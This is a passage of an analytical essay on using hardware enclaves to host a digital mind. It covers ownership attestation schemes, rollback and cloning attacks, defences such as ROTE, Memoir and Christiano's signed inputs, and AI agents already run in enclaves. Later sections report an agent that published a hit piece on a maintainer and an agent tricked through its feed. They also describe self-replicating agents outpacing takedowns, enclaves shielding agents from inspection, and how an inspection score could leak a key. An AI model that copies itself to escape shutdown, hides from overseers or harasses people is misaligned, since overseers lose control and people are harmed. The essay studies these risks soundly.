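Attacks with an interposer require physical access to the server. If Ada can establish that the server is in a well-guarded building, these attacks are much less likely, even though the processor is no more resistant to them. Several schemes aim to prove this by linking a chip to an organisation.

AMD's is the oldest, and works by replacing the signing key. Sakurai explains that AMD keeps a secret for each registered cloud company and derives a key from it, which the company can install on machines it designates. A report signed with that key comes with a certificate naming the company. But the chip's own versioned key protects the company's key on its way to the chip, as Shen and Qin note. On Milan, someone with the root seed might therefore also be able to take the company's key and sign reports in the company's name.

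Intel leaves the signing key unchanged and records ownership in a separate signed file. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines this file, which links a platform's identifying number to its owner. Ada compares that number with the one in the server's evidence. *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel) announces the first version of a tool for the scheme. So far, the tool extracts the identifying numbers.

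Bronk and colleagues acknowledge that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as whoever signs it, and that the signer need not be the owner. They also say there is no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, so it stays valid until it expires, by default after five years. They recommend a factory reset when an owner sells a server, which gives the platform a new number so that old endorsements no longer apply to it. Without the reset, Ada could receive an endorsement from a respected company for a machine the company sold two years ago.

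Sakurai's own scheme, TEE Anchor, works much the same way for all the main server enclaves. Any organisation can sign the identifying numbers of its chips, and can revoke a signature without waiting for the chip maker. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests. The check also limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. The maker's certificate ties every attestation key to one chip, so a thief with the key of a chip outside the organisation can sign only as that chip, whose number the organisation has never signed.

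*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) uses an additional security chip called a TPM, or a software version of one. The enclave's report covers a key belonging to the TPM, and the cloud company certifies that the TPM is in its data centre. Sakurai objects that this exposes the scheme to attacks on TPMs, and cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds. The delay would hardly matter to Ada, who does this once before a transfer that may take hours, but the extra component is a real drawback.

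The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members can send witnesses to look at a machine, and a majority must approve each new entry. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, only the witnessing was in operation when the post appeared, and continuous monitoring was still planned.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Enclaves covered | Weak point |
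|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider key | AMD, for a registered cloud company | SEV-SNP | depends on the chip's own key |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | the owner or its agent | SGX and TDX | old endorsements remain valid until they expire |
| TEE Anchor | any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and CCA | insiders at the organisation |
| TPM-based assurance | the cloud company | confidential virtual machines | adds a TPM that must also be sound |
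| Proof of Cloud Alliance | several organisations together | machines that members have checked | someone must visit each machine |

Cloud companies currently differ in what they let customers prove about where a virtual machine is running. According to the same post, Microsoft's Azure signs evidence that a virtual machine is running in its cloud, while a TDX report from Google's carried no such signature. Google publishes its start-up firmware, so the post's writer could run it in a basement and obtain a report that looks as if it came from a Google data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

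### The host returns

Schneier describes enclaves as separating the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it, and the customer who controls the data. Proof of ownership partly recombines the first two roles, because the chip maker secures the processor against software attacks but the host has to secure it against physical tampering. Attestation appealed to Ada because she would not have to trust the host, but now she has to find out who the host is and decide whether to trust it.

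The companies and networks that depend on enclaves have largely accepted this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* examined how blockchain networks responded to WireTap and TEE.fail. Every network that published a response either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so, so a valid report alone was not enough to join any of them. One reader asked whether the conclusion was just to trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The writer answered that current enclaves cannot be trusted when an attacker has physical access to the machine, and that those companies are good at preventing such access.

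The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as calling the goal of removing the host from the trust boundary "a bad one". In Glaze's view, the real benefit is making it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data. A company that secretly attacked its customers could lose its whole business if an employee revealed it. This argument is fair for a hospital that rents from a large cloud company, but it applies much less to a small host like Ada's, or wherever a government can order a company to cooperate in secret.

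An enclave still gives Ada some protection when she has to trust a named host. The host's administrators would need a working software attack or physical access to the server, whereas on an ordinary machine they could just copy her. If there are guards and entry records at the building, an attack by one bribed technician is harder to carry out and easier to trace. But an endorsement that names the small company Ada knows little about adds almost nothing, since she already suspected that the company owned the server.

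Ada could look for a signer she trusts for other reasons. Her friends in the other city might own a server together, keep it in a room they control and sign its chip's number with TEE Anchor. A larger community of digital minds could do the same through a trustee that inspects machines and seals their cases. Chuang and colleagues describe a strict version, in which customers release secrets only to individual processors they know are in secure places. The owners would then have a stake in Ada's welfare, but she would be relying on them in much the way attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

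An emulation spread over many servers would need this evidence for every one of them. Suppose a copy needs 435 servers, and each has an independent chance of one in a thousand of being somewhere other than its endorsement claims. The chance that at least one is in the wrong place is

1 − 0.999<sup>435</sup> ≈ 35 percent

One misplaced server would hold only a small part of the mind's state. But if every server received *K* to decrypt its share, that one server could expose the whole stored copy. Ada should therefore encrypt each share with its own key and release each key only to the processor she expects to hold that share.

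## Old states and extra copies

Ada's fifth premise is that the copy's current state is the one that runs, and that it runs only once. A genuine enclave with a perfect report does not ensure this, because the launch measurement would be the same for this morning's copy, last year's, and each of ten copies running side by side. The premise matters because a host that can rewind the copy can reword a request until one version succeeds.

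Attacks such as CacheWarp restore old memory contents while a program is running. A host can often get a similar result without attacking the processor, by stopping the enclave and choosing which saved state to give it when it restarts.

### Sealed storage

An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so anything it needs to keep must be stored on a disk that the host controls. SGX protects this data by sealing it. The processor derives a key from its own secret and the enclave's identity, and the enclave uses the key to encrypt and authenticate the data. Only an enclave with the same identity on the same processor can open the sealed file. The host can't read or alter the file, but it can keep every version and return any of them.

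*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank account. An enclave seals a file that records a balance of 300. The account holder then sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, which leaves nothing. If the host restarts the enclave with the old file, the account holder can spend the money again. The enclave cannot detect this, because the processor keeps no record of which file is newest.

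Confidential virtual machines have the same weakness. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) points out that a host can replace an entire encrypted disk with an earlier version. Even if every block has an authentication tag, the old tags still match the old data. *Chimera* (2026) describes the danger that, in networks whose members vote on what to record, a member that returns to an earlier state can vote twice.

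Ada has already arranged for the copy to encrypt its saves so that only the trustee can unlock them. But the trustee also has to know which save is the latest, because a trustee who checks only the attestation report would unlock last year's save as readily as last night's.

### Several enclaves from one state

The host can create a second copy without restoring an old state. Briongos and Soriente (2023) explain in *No Forking Way* that SGX stops a host from copying a running enclave's memory into another enclave, and from opening a sealed file on a different processor. However, the host can start as many enclaves with the same program on one processor as the machine has room for, and they can all open the same sealed files. Intel acknowledges that it provides no way to tell these enclaves apart.

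Suppose three inputs should reach one enclave in order. The host starts two enclaves from the same state, *S*<sub>0</sub>, and divides the inputs between them:

```
Intended:   S0 → input 1 → input 2 → input 3

Forked:     S0 → input 1 → input 2
            S0 → input 3
```

If the third input were a question from one of Ada's friends, a copy that had never received the first two inputs would answer it, and neither copy would notice anything wrong.

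*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 of the 72 SGX applications examined, about 20 percent, were vulnerable to cloning attacks. Eleven of the 14 had no protection against forks. The other three used a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up, to reject old files, but this did not stop the host from running two enclaves at once. Databases had the highest rate, with 64 percent of those in the sample vulnerable. These figures come mostly from reading designs and source code, but the team also carried out the attack on one application, BI-SGX.

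BI-SGX lets researchers run calculations on private data. Other researchers had proposed a fix that labels each record with the value of a counter, so that no two records should share a label. The team started two enclaves and, after the first had raised the counter, paused it until the second had raised it too. If the counter began at 7, both enclaves then read 9 and gave that label to different records. The host could answer a request for record 9 with either one.

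The study's own defence, CloneBuster, lets an enclave check for clones of itself. Enclaves running the same program repeatedly fill the same small part of the processor's cache and time how long their data takes to read back. If a clone is running, its data pushes out the other enclave's data and the reads slow down. In tests this detected clones very reliably and reduced performance by at most 4 percent. However, it works only for enclaves on the same machine, and the host can cause a false alarm by filling that part of the cache itself. Briongos and Soriente designed it against an intruder who has taken over a cloud company's operating system, not against a malicious cloud company, which is what Ada fears. Two copies of a mind that detected each other would also have to decide which of them should stop.

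Ada's transfer avoids cloning at the start. Every loader generates its own key pair, so if the host starts two loaders, only one can open the message that carries *K*. But the host could later tell her that the server crashed just after *K* arrived and ask her to send it again. She cannot tell whether the crash really happened, and if she agrees, she may end up with two copies.

### Counters and crashes

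*Quantum one-time programs* (2012) explains that limiting a program to one run requires outside help, such as secure hardware. The simplest kind is a monotonic counter. The enclave raises the counter before each save and writes the new number into the file. When it restarts, it accepts only a file whose number matches the counter. Early SGX machines kept these counters in flash memory outside the processor. Matetic and colleagues found that each increase took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. At one write every 250 milliseconds, it would wear out in three days, and at one a minute, in two years. Removing the battery that preserves the computer's start-up settings erased all the counters.

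Intel has since removed the trusted counter service from SGX on Linux. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) notes that TDX and AMD's SEV have no trusted counters either. Chip designers could include them. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes an enclave design for small devices with built-in protection against rollback and cloning.

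A counter that goes up only at each save doesn't stop the host from rerunning the time between saves. If the copy saves itself every hour, the host can restart it from the last save and make it live through the hour again with different inputs. To prevent this, the record has to change with every new input.

Crashes are a more serious problem. If the power fails after the counter goes up but before the new file reaches the disk, every file on the disk will have a number that is too low, and the enclave will reject them all from then on. A mind would be lost this way, whereas the owner of a password checker could reinstall the program.

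*Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, solves this by storing a hash of all the inputs so far instead of a count of them. The hash, *h*, is kept in a small protected memory. Each input *r* changes it to H(*h* ‖ *r*), just as each new entry changes a run-time register in TDX.

After a crash, the host supplies the last saved state, which includes its own hash *h*′, and the input *r*′ that supposedly came next. The program checks whether H(*h*′ ‖ *r*′) equals the protected hash. If it does, the program repeats the lost step. The host can't substitute a different input, and it learns nothing new from the repetition because the program always responds to the same input in the same way.

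Memoir changes the protected hash before the program handles the input. Otherwise, someone guessing a password could watch how long the program took and, if the delay suggested a wrong guess, cut the power before the program recorded the attempt. A host could similarly ask a mind a question, watch for signs of hesitation, and then erase the conversation.

Memoir's experiments used the protected memory on a security chip. That memory tolerates about 100,000 writes, so at one write a second it would last less than 28 hours. A second version of Memoir writes to the memory only twice each time the computer starts, but needs a backup power supply so that it can make a final record before the machine turns off.

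### Machines that remember for each other

ROTE keeps the counter on other people's machines. Whenever an enclave changes its state, it sends the new count to a group of enclaves on other processors. After a restart, it asks them for the latest count and rejects any older file. If the group has to tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* unreachable ones, its size must be

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

Tolerating two compromised machines and one unreachable machine requires five machines in total. Each update has to reach four of them, and a restarting enclave has to get replies from four. Any two sets of four share at least three machines. At most two of those are compromised, so at least one honest machine will report the latest count.

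Matetic and colleagues measured 1 to 2 milliseconds per update on a local network. In their model, an attacker can defeat the group only by resetting all its machines to their initial state. Giantsidi and colleagues built a newer registry that takes 0.68 milliseconds. It stores a few hundred bytes for each file system, including a hash that covers all the saved data, much like the root of Ada's hash tree. Most of their test programs slowed down by less than 10 percent. These delays are small enough for a mind, so the slowdown is no longer a good reason to go without protection.

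It is hard to find machines to trust. A host that owned the entire group could reset all of it at once, so Ada would want members with different owners. Briongos and Soriente add that a host could fork the group during setup, which is why ROTE relies on a trusted administrator then. Someone with stolen attestation keys might also fill the group with false members.

Ada's friends could help detect a fork. Users of a service who trust one another can do this by comparing what they have seen. If a copy of Ada told one friend about a quarrel and later knew nothing of it, that would expose the host, though probably only after the host had got what it wanted.

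### Christiano's signed inputs

Christiano's scheme for a single timeline applies the same idea to everything that reaches the mind. It uses a small tamper-resistant device with a secret key and a counter *k*:

1. The host gives the device an input *x*.
2. The device signs the pair (*x*, *k*) and adds one to *k*.
3. The program around the mind checks the signature and compares *k* with the number it expects next.
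4. If they match, the program passes *x* to the mind and adds one to the number it expects. Otherwise it refuses to take the step.

In Christiano's version, encryption protects the program that does the checking. In Ada's case, the enclave would protect it. Suppose the host sends three inputs, dislikes the answer to the second and tries to rewind:

| What the host does | Number the device signs | Number the copy expects | Result |
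|---|---|---|---|
| sends "Good morning" | 1 | 1 | the copy replies |
| sends "Show me your diary" | 2 | 2 | the copy declines |
| sends "Goodbye" | 3 | 3 | the copy replies |
| restores the state after "Good morning" and sends "Your friend needs your diary" | 4 | 2 | the program refuses the step |

The device will never sign another input numbered 2. The restored copy will accept only the original input, the request for the diary, and will decline that request again.

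A mind can still duplicate itself on purpose. It gets a second device's public key and starts the new copy with that key, so each copy follows its own count. A trusted person or company could also do the signing over a network, though each new input would then require a round trip. A group like ROTE's would suit this role. If signing took 2 milliseconds, a copy running at 100 times human speed would experience the delay as a fifth of a second, and it could keep thinking while it waited.

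The scheme does not prevent exact re-runs, in which the host restores an old state and feeds it the same signed inputs in the same order. This is harmless for a password checker, but a mind would live through the same events again, including any painful ones. Philosophers disagree about whether an identical repetition adds to the suffering. Contrary to Memoir's reasoning, the host might also learn something from re-runs by watching a different part of memory each time.

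Re-runs are exact only if the same inputs always produce the same thoughts. Parno and colleagues name time, random numbers and multithreading as the main reasons a program might behave differently when re-run. If the copy took fresh random numbers from the processor, the host could repeat a conversation with the same inputs until it went the way the host wanted. The copy's software would therefore need to draw random numbers from a seed in its saved state, treat the time as a signed input and always do its arithmetic in the same order. This would be hard for an emulation spread over hundreds of servers.

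An enclave can limit re-runs better than encryption does. Anyone who holds Christiano's encrypted program can re-run it, but Ada's host needs the trustee to unlock an old save, and the trustee can refuse to unlock the same save twice without good evidence of a crash. All of this assumes the enclave is sound, because a host that could edit the copy could also remove the check on the numbers.

### Devices that reveal one secret of two

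Christiano also describes a variant with simpler hardware, in which each device holds two secrets and reveals either one, but never both. Cryptographers call such a device a one-time memory, and *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) traces the idea to work by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum in 2008.

A trusted manufacturer gives every device a serial number and puts two signatures in it, one for the bit 0 and one for the bit 1. The mind starts with a list of 100 devices. To take a step, the host submits an input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the step after that. The mind's program hashes all of this to 100 bits. The host must then use each bit to choose which secret to take from the corresponding device, and show the results. With only four devices and invented hashes, a rewind would fail like this:

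```
Device:                           1   2   3   4
"Show me your diary":             0   1   1   0
"Your friend needs your diary":   0   0   1   1
```

The host has already taken secret 1 from device 2 and secret 0 from device 4. After a rewind, it would need each device's other secret to use the second wording, but the devices no longer provide them.

A 100-bit hash is too short to stop a determined host, which could search for two inputs with the same hash and use both. A brute-force search takes about 2<sup>50</sup> (10<sup>15</sup>) attempts, which ordinary graphics processors can manage. Using 256 devices per step would raise this to 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, but a copy that accepted one bundle of inputs every second would then use up about 22 million devices a day. The variant seems practical only for a mind that rarely receives outside input.

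Christiano thought such devices might be somewhat easier to build than general trusted hardware. They are simpler to inspect, but according to *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024), it is unclear how to make them secure without quantum technology.

### Restarting a lost mind

A mind with a single timeline is hard to restore from a backup. Suppose a fire destroys the server and Ada's trustee has a save from a month earlier. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the saved copy can catch up only by receiving every signed input the lost copy received that month. A hostile host would probably not provide them, and without them the backup would reject every new input, because the input number it expects would be a month out of date.

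The same commenter suggested an exception, in which several trusted parties certify that the main copy is gone and allow the backup to accept new inputs. The mind would still lose everything since the save, and the commenter asked whether anyone would be content to return to who they were ten years ago. Frequent saves make the loss smaller.

Burke and colleagues built a system that allows such exceptions for ordinary software. A trusted program checks each request to restore an earlier version against a policy, and records who asked for it and why in a log that nobody can secretly alter. They warn that the list of permitted versions must be up to date, because an attacker could otherwise present an old list and restore a version that the owner has since ruled out. Ada's trustee would also need to number each permission to restart, so that the host could not use it twice.

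It is harder to establish that the original is gone. The host could report a fire, disconnect the server and keep the original running in secret. The timer in Ada's loader could help if it pauses the original whenever the trustee's daily approval fails to arrive. The trustee would stop sending approvals and wait more than a day before unlocking the backup. By then, the timer should have paused any hidden original. This works only if the enclave is sound and the host cannot slow the timer's clock.

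Ada has to decide in advance how much evidence of a loss the trustee should require. If it requires too little, it might create a second copy by mistake, and if it requires too much, she might be left with no running copy.

### Pausing and deletion

None of these defences guarantees that the copy will keep running. The program inside the enclave can reject a bad input only while it is running, and the host can stop it by withholding power or processor time. Encryption protects information but can't prevent this.

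People outside the machine can at least notice when a mind has been stopped or forked. The commenter who wanted minds to post to a blockchain suggested that each entry contain the mind's name, a hash of its state and a pointer to its previous entry. If the entries stopped, friends would know something was wrong. If two different entries pointed to the same predecessor, friends would know someone had forked the mind, and the mind could refuse to go on. The log would not reveal identical copies, because they would publish identical entries.

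The commenter who suggested an agency to punish hosts also wanted each host to show that it still held a fresh state of every mind. Ada's trustee could act as that agency by requiring a deposit from the host and a daily signed report with the copy's step count and latest hash. A host that deleted the copy would lose the deposit, which would probably deter a business but not a criminal who had already got what they wanted. The trustee also could not always tell sabotage from a power cut.

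Ada can limit the damage by having the copy send its encrypted saves to several other hosts. Storing a save does not break the single timeline, because a save that nobody has started is not a second mind. If the copy sends a save every hour, a host that deletes the running copy destroys about an hour of its life, provided the trustee lets it restart elsewhere. The host could block the saves beforehand, but then the signed receipts would stop arriving, and the copy could refuse new inputs until they resumed.

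## AI agents that already run in enclaves, and the case against sealing them in

No public project has put digital minds in enclaves, but since 2024 several have put AI agents in them. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as posting messages or spending money, and then carries them out. These projects are the closest thing to a test of Ada's plan. They have also led people to ask whether anyone should seal an AI system away from the people around it.

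### An account whose password no human knew

On October 29, 2024, an agent called TEE_HEE began posting on X, formerly Twitter. Nous Research, an AI company, had built it with Teleport, a project of the blockchain company Flashbots. Other AI accounts were already popular, but their makers knew the passwords and could have written the posts themselves. People who have seen a password can't prove that they have forgotten it. The team therefore had a program in an enclave replace the passwords:

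1. The makers gave the program the address and password of an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed its password.
2. Using a browser inside the enclave, the program logged in to the X account, changed that password too and linked the account to the email address. It removed any phone number, connected apps and other logins.
3. It then obtained an attestation report that contained the account's name. The published program would request such a report only after taking over the account.
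4. It obtained a token, a credential that lets software post without the password, and posted every 30 minutes.

The wallet was simpler because the program could generate the secret key inside the enclave and keep it there. The agent ran in an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine with no administrator login. Its makers could stop it but had no ordinary way to read or change it.

Phala's *truth of AI Agent* explains how outsiders could check the report. Phala developed Dstack, the software that ran the virtual machine. One of the run-time registers recorded the hash of a settings file, and that file identified the agent's program by the program's hash. The file also contained secrets, so the makers could not publish it. Phala solved this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof showed that the file with the recorded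 hash contained the line naming the published program.

It checked only that line, so outsiders had to trust that none of the hidden settings changed what the agent did. Phala also acknowledged that the operating system's build was not yet fully reproducible. According to Phala, registers 0 to 2 identify the kernel and the first file system, but registers 1 and 2 were still zero in the report it decoded. Unless another field covered the kernel, the report did not show which kernel had started.

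The biggest gap was that the language model ran outside the enclave. The enclave held the agent's memory and the program that drove it, but the agent reached the model through a service called OpenRouter. Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run the requests faithfully. Anyone who controlled that service could have dictated the agent's posts without changing the attestation report.

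X was also outside the enclave, and a platform can always close an account. The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025) describes how X suspended another AI agent's account and restored it within hours.

Within hours of the launch, a cryptocurrency token named $TEE was worth nearly $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024). It soon fell to $20 million. The makers denied any connection, and Phala argued that the attestation data proved the agent had no link to the token. At most, the data could show that the program had not created the token, since they could not cover purchases by the people who built it.

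The makers had also limited the experiment to seven days, after which the program would print the passwords for them. It is unclear whether they then took the account back. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows someone was still changing the project's code on November 7, nine days after the launch. Phala had said even hackers with physical access to the machine could not tamper with the agent, but a year later TEE.fail showed that an interposer could defeat TDX.

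Later designs have tried to fill some of the gaps. *TEE.CEO*, a proposal on Flashbots' forum, runs the language model itself in an enclave on an Nvidia H200. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) uses mathematical proofs instead of an enclave to verify which weights an agent is running, so nobody has to trust a chip maker for that check. The agent calculates its 416 weights from its secret key, and computers on a blockchain check a proof of this at every step, rejecting any step that uses other weights. The agent ran for 2.36 days. Its weights never change, so it cannot learn by adjusting them, and the owner of its machine could still stop or seize it.

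Even developers of AI agents still rarely use enclaves. *TEE integration*, part of the documentation for the popular agent framework ElizaOS, presents them as an option and says most agents don't need one.

### Whose interests the enclave serves

Larger companies use attestation to reassure users that their messages stay private from the company running the servers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp. In both, the user's device sends a request only to servers whose attested software it accepts, though Meta's system was among those with the relay flaw. Neither system protects the model from the company running it, which can change or replace the model at will. Apple also designs the chips in its servers.

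An enclave can also protect a company's model from outsiders. An evaluator may want to test a model without revealing the questions, while the developer wants to keep the weights secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a pilot by the software group OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, a small old model, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins. Both sides read and signed the test code before the enclave ran it. Under the agreed procedure, the enclave sent out the results, then shut down and deleted everything left inside, which would have ended that copy of the model if it had been a digital mind.

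TEE_HEE is closer to Ada's case because its enclave kept the agent's own makers from interfering with it. But they built it that way to convince the public that nobody was secretly controlling it.

### Why builders want agents nobody controls

For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) asked people who work on such agents what they hoped to gain. They held 13 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, mostly with developers and founders recruited through emails and referrals. They also analyzed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and the Ethereum blockchain. The study is good evidence of what builders want and what has gone wrong for them. It is weaker evidence that the benefits are real, because many of the speakers had a business interest in the technology and the study did not set out to interview people harmed by agents.

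The main motive was distrust of people. One developer said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said that investors need not fear a sudden sale of an agent's assets if only the agent holds the keys. Several disliked giving any single company the power to change an agent. The benefits they described were for people, and none of the motives in the study was the agent's own welfare. For example, anyone can check on a public blockchain whether an agent has paid out money as agreed, and the agent can keep carrying out a group's policy after the members who wrote it have left.

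Several interviewees had learned that an enclave does not make an agent's judgement reliable. In Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents in enclaves create new agents, adversaries flooded one agent's X feed with messages about "Betty's token" until it believed it owned the token. The adversaries changed the agent's belief without touching its program, and a lying host could do the same to Ada's copy.

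The interviewees also struggled to say who is responsible when an agent does harm. Nobody can punish the agent, and the law does not recognise it as a person. Hu and colleagues ask whether to blame the developer, the owners of the machines, the agent's token holders, or no one, and consider the question largely unresolved. One developer's team accepted legal responsibility in connection with a token that someone else had launched, because the team controlled whether the agent kept running. By that reasoning, Ada's host might be responsible for everything the copy did, because it could switch the copy off, even though it could not see what the copy was planning. Some hosts would probably refuse to run sealed minds if they had to accept that responsibility.

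### Stopping a sealed agent

Hu and colleagues write that no higher power can control or shut down an agent of this kind. That is wrong for an agent in a single enclave. TEE_HEE's makers pointed out that they could unplug its machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly notes that a wallet lets an agent spend money but doesn't prevent its operator from shutting down the servers. One developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed said that most current agents collapse when someone cuts off their data or access to outside services.

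An agent becomes hard to stop when it can pay for new machines and copy itself to them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, distinguish four levels of independence. A person pays for a level 1 agent. A level 2 agent earns its own keep but still depends on one host. At level 3 it copies itself to other hosts, and it survives as a group if

λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>

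where the two rates count the copies it starts and the copies other people shut down. If it starts three a day and the authorities find two, it gains one a day. A level 4 agent can also rewrite its own methods when platforms try to block it. None of this requires an enclave, but enclaves would help the agent, because whoever shut down one copy could not search its memory for the others.

Ada's copy would be easier to stop, because it wants a single timeline. If the host turns off the server and the trustee refuses to unlock a save, the copy stays stopped. An agent that puts survival above everything else would not accept this arrangement.

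It may be harder to find out whether an agent needs stopping if it runs in an enclave. In 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, which was not in an enclave, published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. According to the maintainer's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's anonymous operator left it running for six more days. The operator also switched between several companies' models, so no one company saw everything the agent was doing. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine, which left its internal workings unrecoverable. Before the deletion, a cloud company hosting an ordinary virtual machine could have looked inside it. If the machine had been confidential, the company could only have left it running or shut it down without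 knowing what it held.

Spore.fun's server automatically stops running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. This removes agents that investors have abandoned, but a harmful agent that made money would keep running. If the agent were a digital mind, the rule would kill it because investors had lost interest.

### Hidden mistreatment

Sealing a digital mind in an enclave could also harm the mind. *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, an essay on how society might regulate digital minds, argues that protecting them would require monitoring whether others respect their basic interests, such as avoiding pointless suffering. It also warns that badly designed rules could push the creation of digital minds beyond the monitors' reach. The essay does not discuss enclaves, but they would be a convenient place to hide digital minds from monitors.

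The hardware that might prevent the abuse Christiano feared could also conceal it. In Ada's plan, she writes the loader and the host is the possible attacker. Suppose instead that someone steals a mind, rents a server and writes a loader that starts the mind in a simulated torture chamber. The attestation report would be valid, but the enclave would protect the torturer, because the host's staff could not see what was happening and a court could not order them to reveal memory they have no means to read.

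Banning enclaves would not stop a torturer who owned a computer and kept it at home. The objection to enclaves is stronger for rented machines, because without enclaves a host could at least respond to a complaint or a warrant. If the victim ran a hundred times faster than a human, a week spent obtaining a warrant would be almost two years of its life.

Inspectors would also have to decide which systems needed protection. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* notes that AI systems might fake morally important interests to gain protection. If that protection included a right to privacy in an enclave, a system with something to hide would have a strong reason to claim that it could suffer.

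### Agreed powers of inspection and shutdown

A possible compromise is to define outsiders' powers in the software that the processor measures. Ada's loader could contain a rule that lets certain people pause the copy or run certain tests on it, and nothing else. With a reproducible build, anyone could check that the attested loader contained the rule. The copy, the host and the public would all know the terms before the copy started.

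Builders have tried small versions of this. One was TEE_HEE's seven-day limit, since anyone could read in the published code when the makers would get the passwords back. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes an enclave program that held users' credentials for X but could use them to post only one tweet. *Liquefaction* (2024) calls the general technique key encumbrance, which means giving a program with fixed rules control of a secret key so that no person can use the key freely. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) goes further and proposes halting an agent's enclave at once if the agent crosses a safety threshold, for example through an "unexpected reasoning jump", which might include a digital mind changing its opinion.

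Any such power is also a way in for an attacker who steals the key to it. Ada could require several people to sign each use. Suppose five people hold keys, each has a 5 percent chance of losing theirs to a thief, and each has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief has enough keys | Chance that enough holders can respond |
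|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23 percent | over 99.99 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12 percent | 99 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003 percent | 59 percent |

Requiring three of five seems reasonable for a pause, since a pause is reversible and stops a dangerous mind from acting. Ada might insist on all five for deletion.

Inspection is harder to limit. The inspectors' program could run inside the enclave and send out only a score from 0 to 255, so that nobody outside would read the copy's thoughts. But each score carries eight bits, so a dishonest program could leak a 256-bit key over 32 inspections. The program would therefore have to be public and have no access to keys. It would also need a reliable test for suffering in a digital mind, which nobody has. Until one exists, inspectors could check simpler facts, such as whether the copy still controls its virtual home and whether the host has blocked a complaint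 from the copy.

These terms bind only people who use a loader that contains them, and a torturer would write a loader without them. A host could refuse any loader that was not on an approved list, but the torturer might use an approved loader meant for hospital records and hide the stolen mind in the encrypted file. To prevent that, the list would have to exclude every loader that could start an unknown program, which would restrict ordinary businesses too. An emulation running on hundreds of servers might attract attention by its size alone, but a small mind would not. The terms also work only if the enclave is secure.

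Ada would have to agree to the terms before leaving, since the copy will wake up already bound by them and may regret them. The host would want the power to pause the copy if the law held the host responsible for what the copy did. The inspectors would have to accept limits on what they could see, and the authorities where the server is located would have to accept this limited inspection in place of an ordinary search. The parties would also need to agree on who could change the terms, because anyone who could do so without the others' consent would hold every power the terms were meant to divide.

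In the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, two organisations with everyone on one call took 28 minutes to prepare, approve and run a test of GPT-2, including only 71 seconds of waiting for the computers. The organisations were cooperating, the stakes were nearly zero, and GPT-2 had no opinion to consult. An animal emulation could not give an opinion either, so someone other than the person who wants to run it should negotiate its terms.

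## How long the protection could last

Ada's sixth premise is that the other five stay true for as long as the copy lives. An emulated person might want to live for decades or much longer, but chip makers release a new server processor every few years. SGX was three years old when researchers first stole its attestation keys. A copy that moved onto an AMD Milan server in 2021 would have spent five years on hardware with the flaw that Shen and Qin exploited in 2026.

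Calendar time matters most because it determines how long attackers have to find a way in. A copy that ran 100 times faster than a human brain could live through 50 years in six months, so it would face much less risk per year of life. If the host slowed it to a thousandth of human speed, those 50 years would take 50,000 calendar years. A copy saved on a disk is exposed for as long as it is stored, even though it isn't running.

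### What has to hold for fifty years

For fifty years, almost as long as Intel and AMD have existed, Ada would depend on the company that made the chip, starting with its root signing key. *SoK* traces the chain for TDX from a server's attestation key, through the certification key that certifies it, to a certificate authority run by Intel. Anyone who stole that authority's secret key could certify chips that don't exist. Intel would then have to replace the root key, and every verifier would need to get the new one from a source it trusted.

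The company also has to stay honest under all its future owners and managers. According to Shen and Qin, a host can load new SEV firmware into a running AMD server. This lets the host repair a flaw without stopping the copy. But malicious firmware signed by AMD could probably take control beneath a copy that had passed attestation years before. A government could order the company to sign such firmware and forbid it to tell anyone. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so the US government could give that order to any of them.

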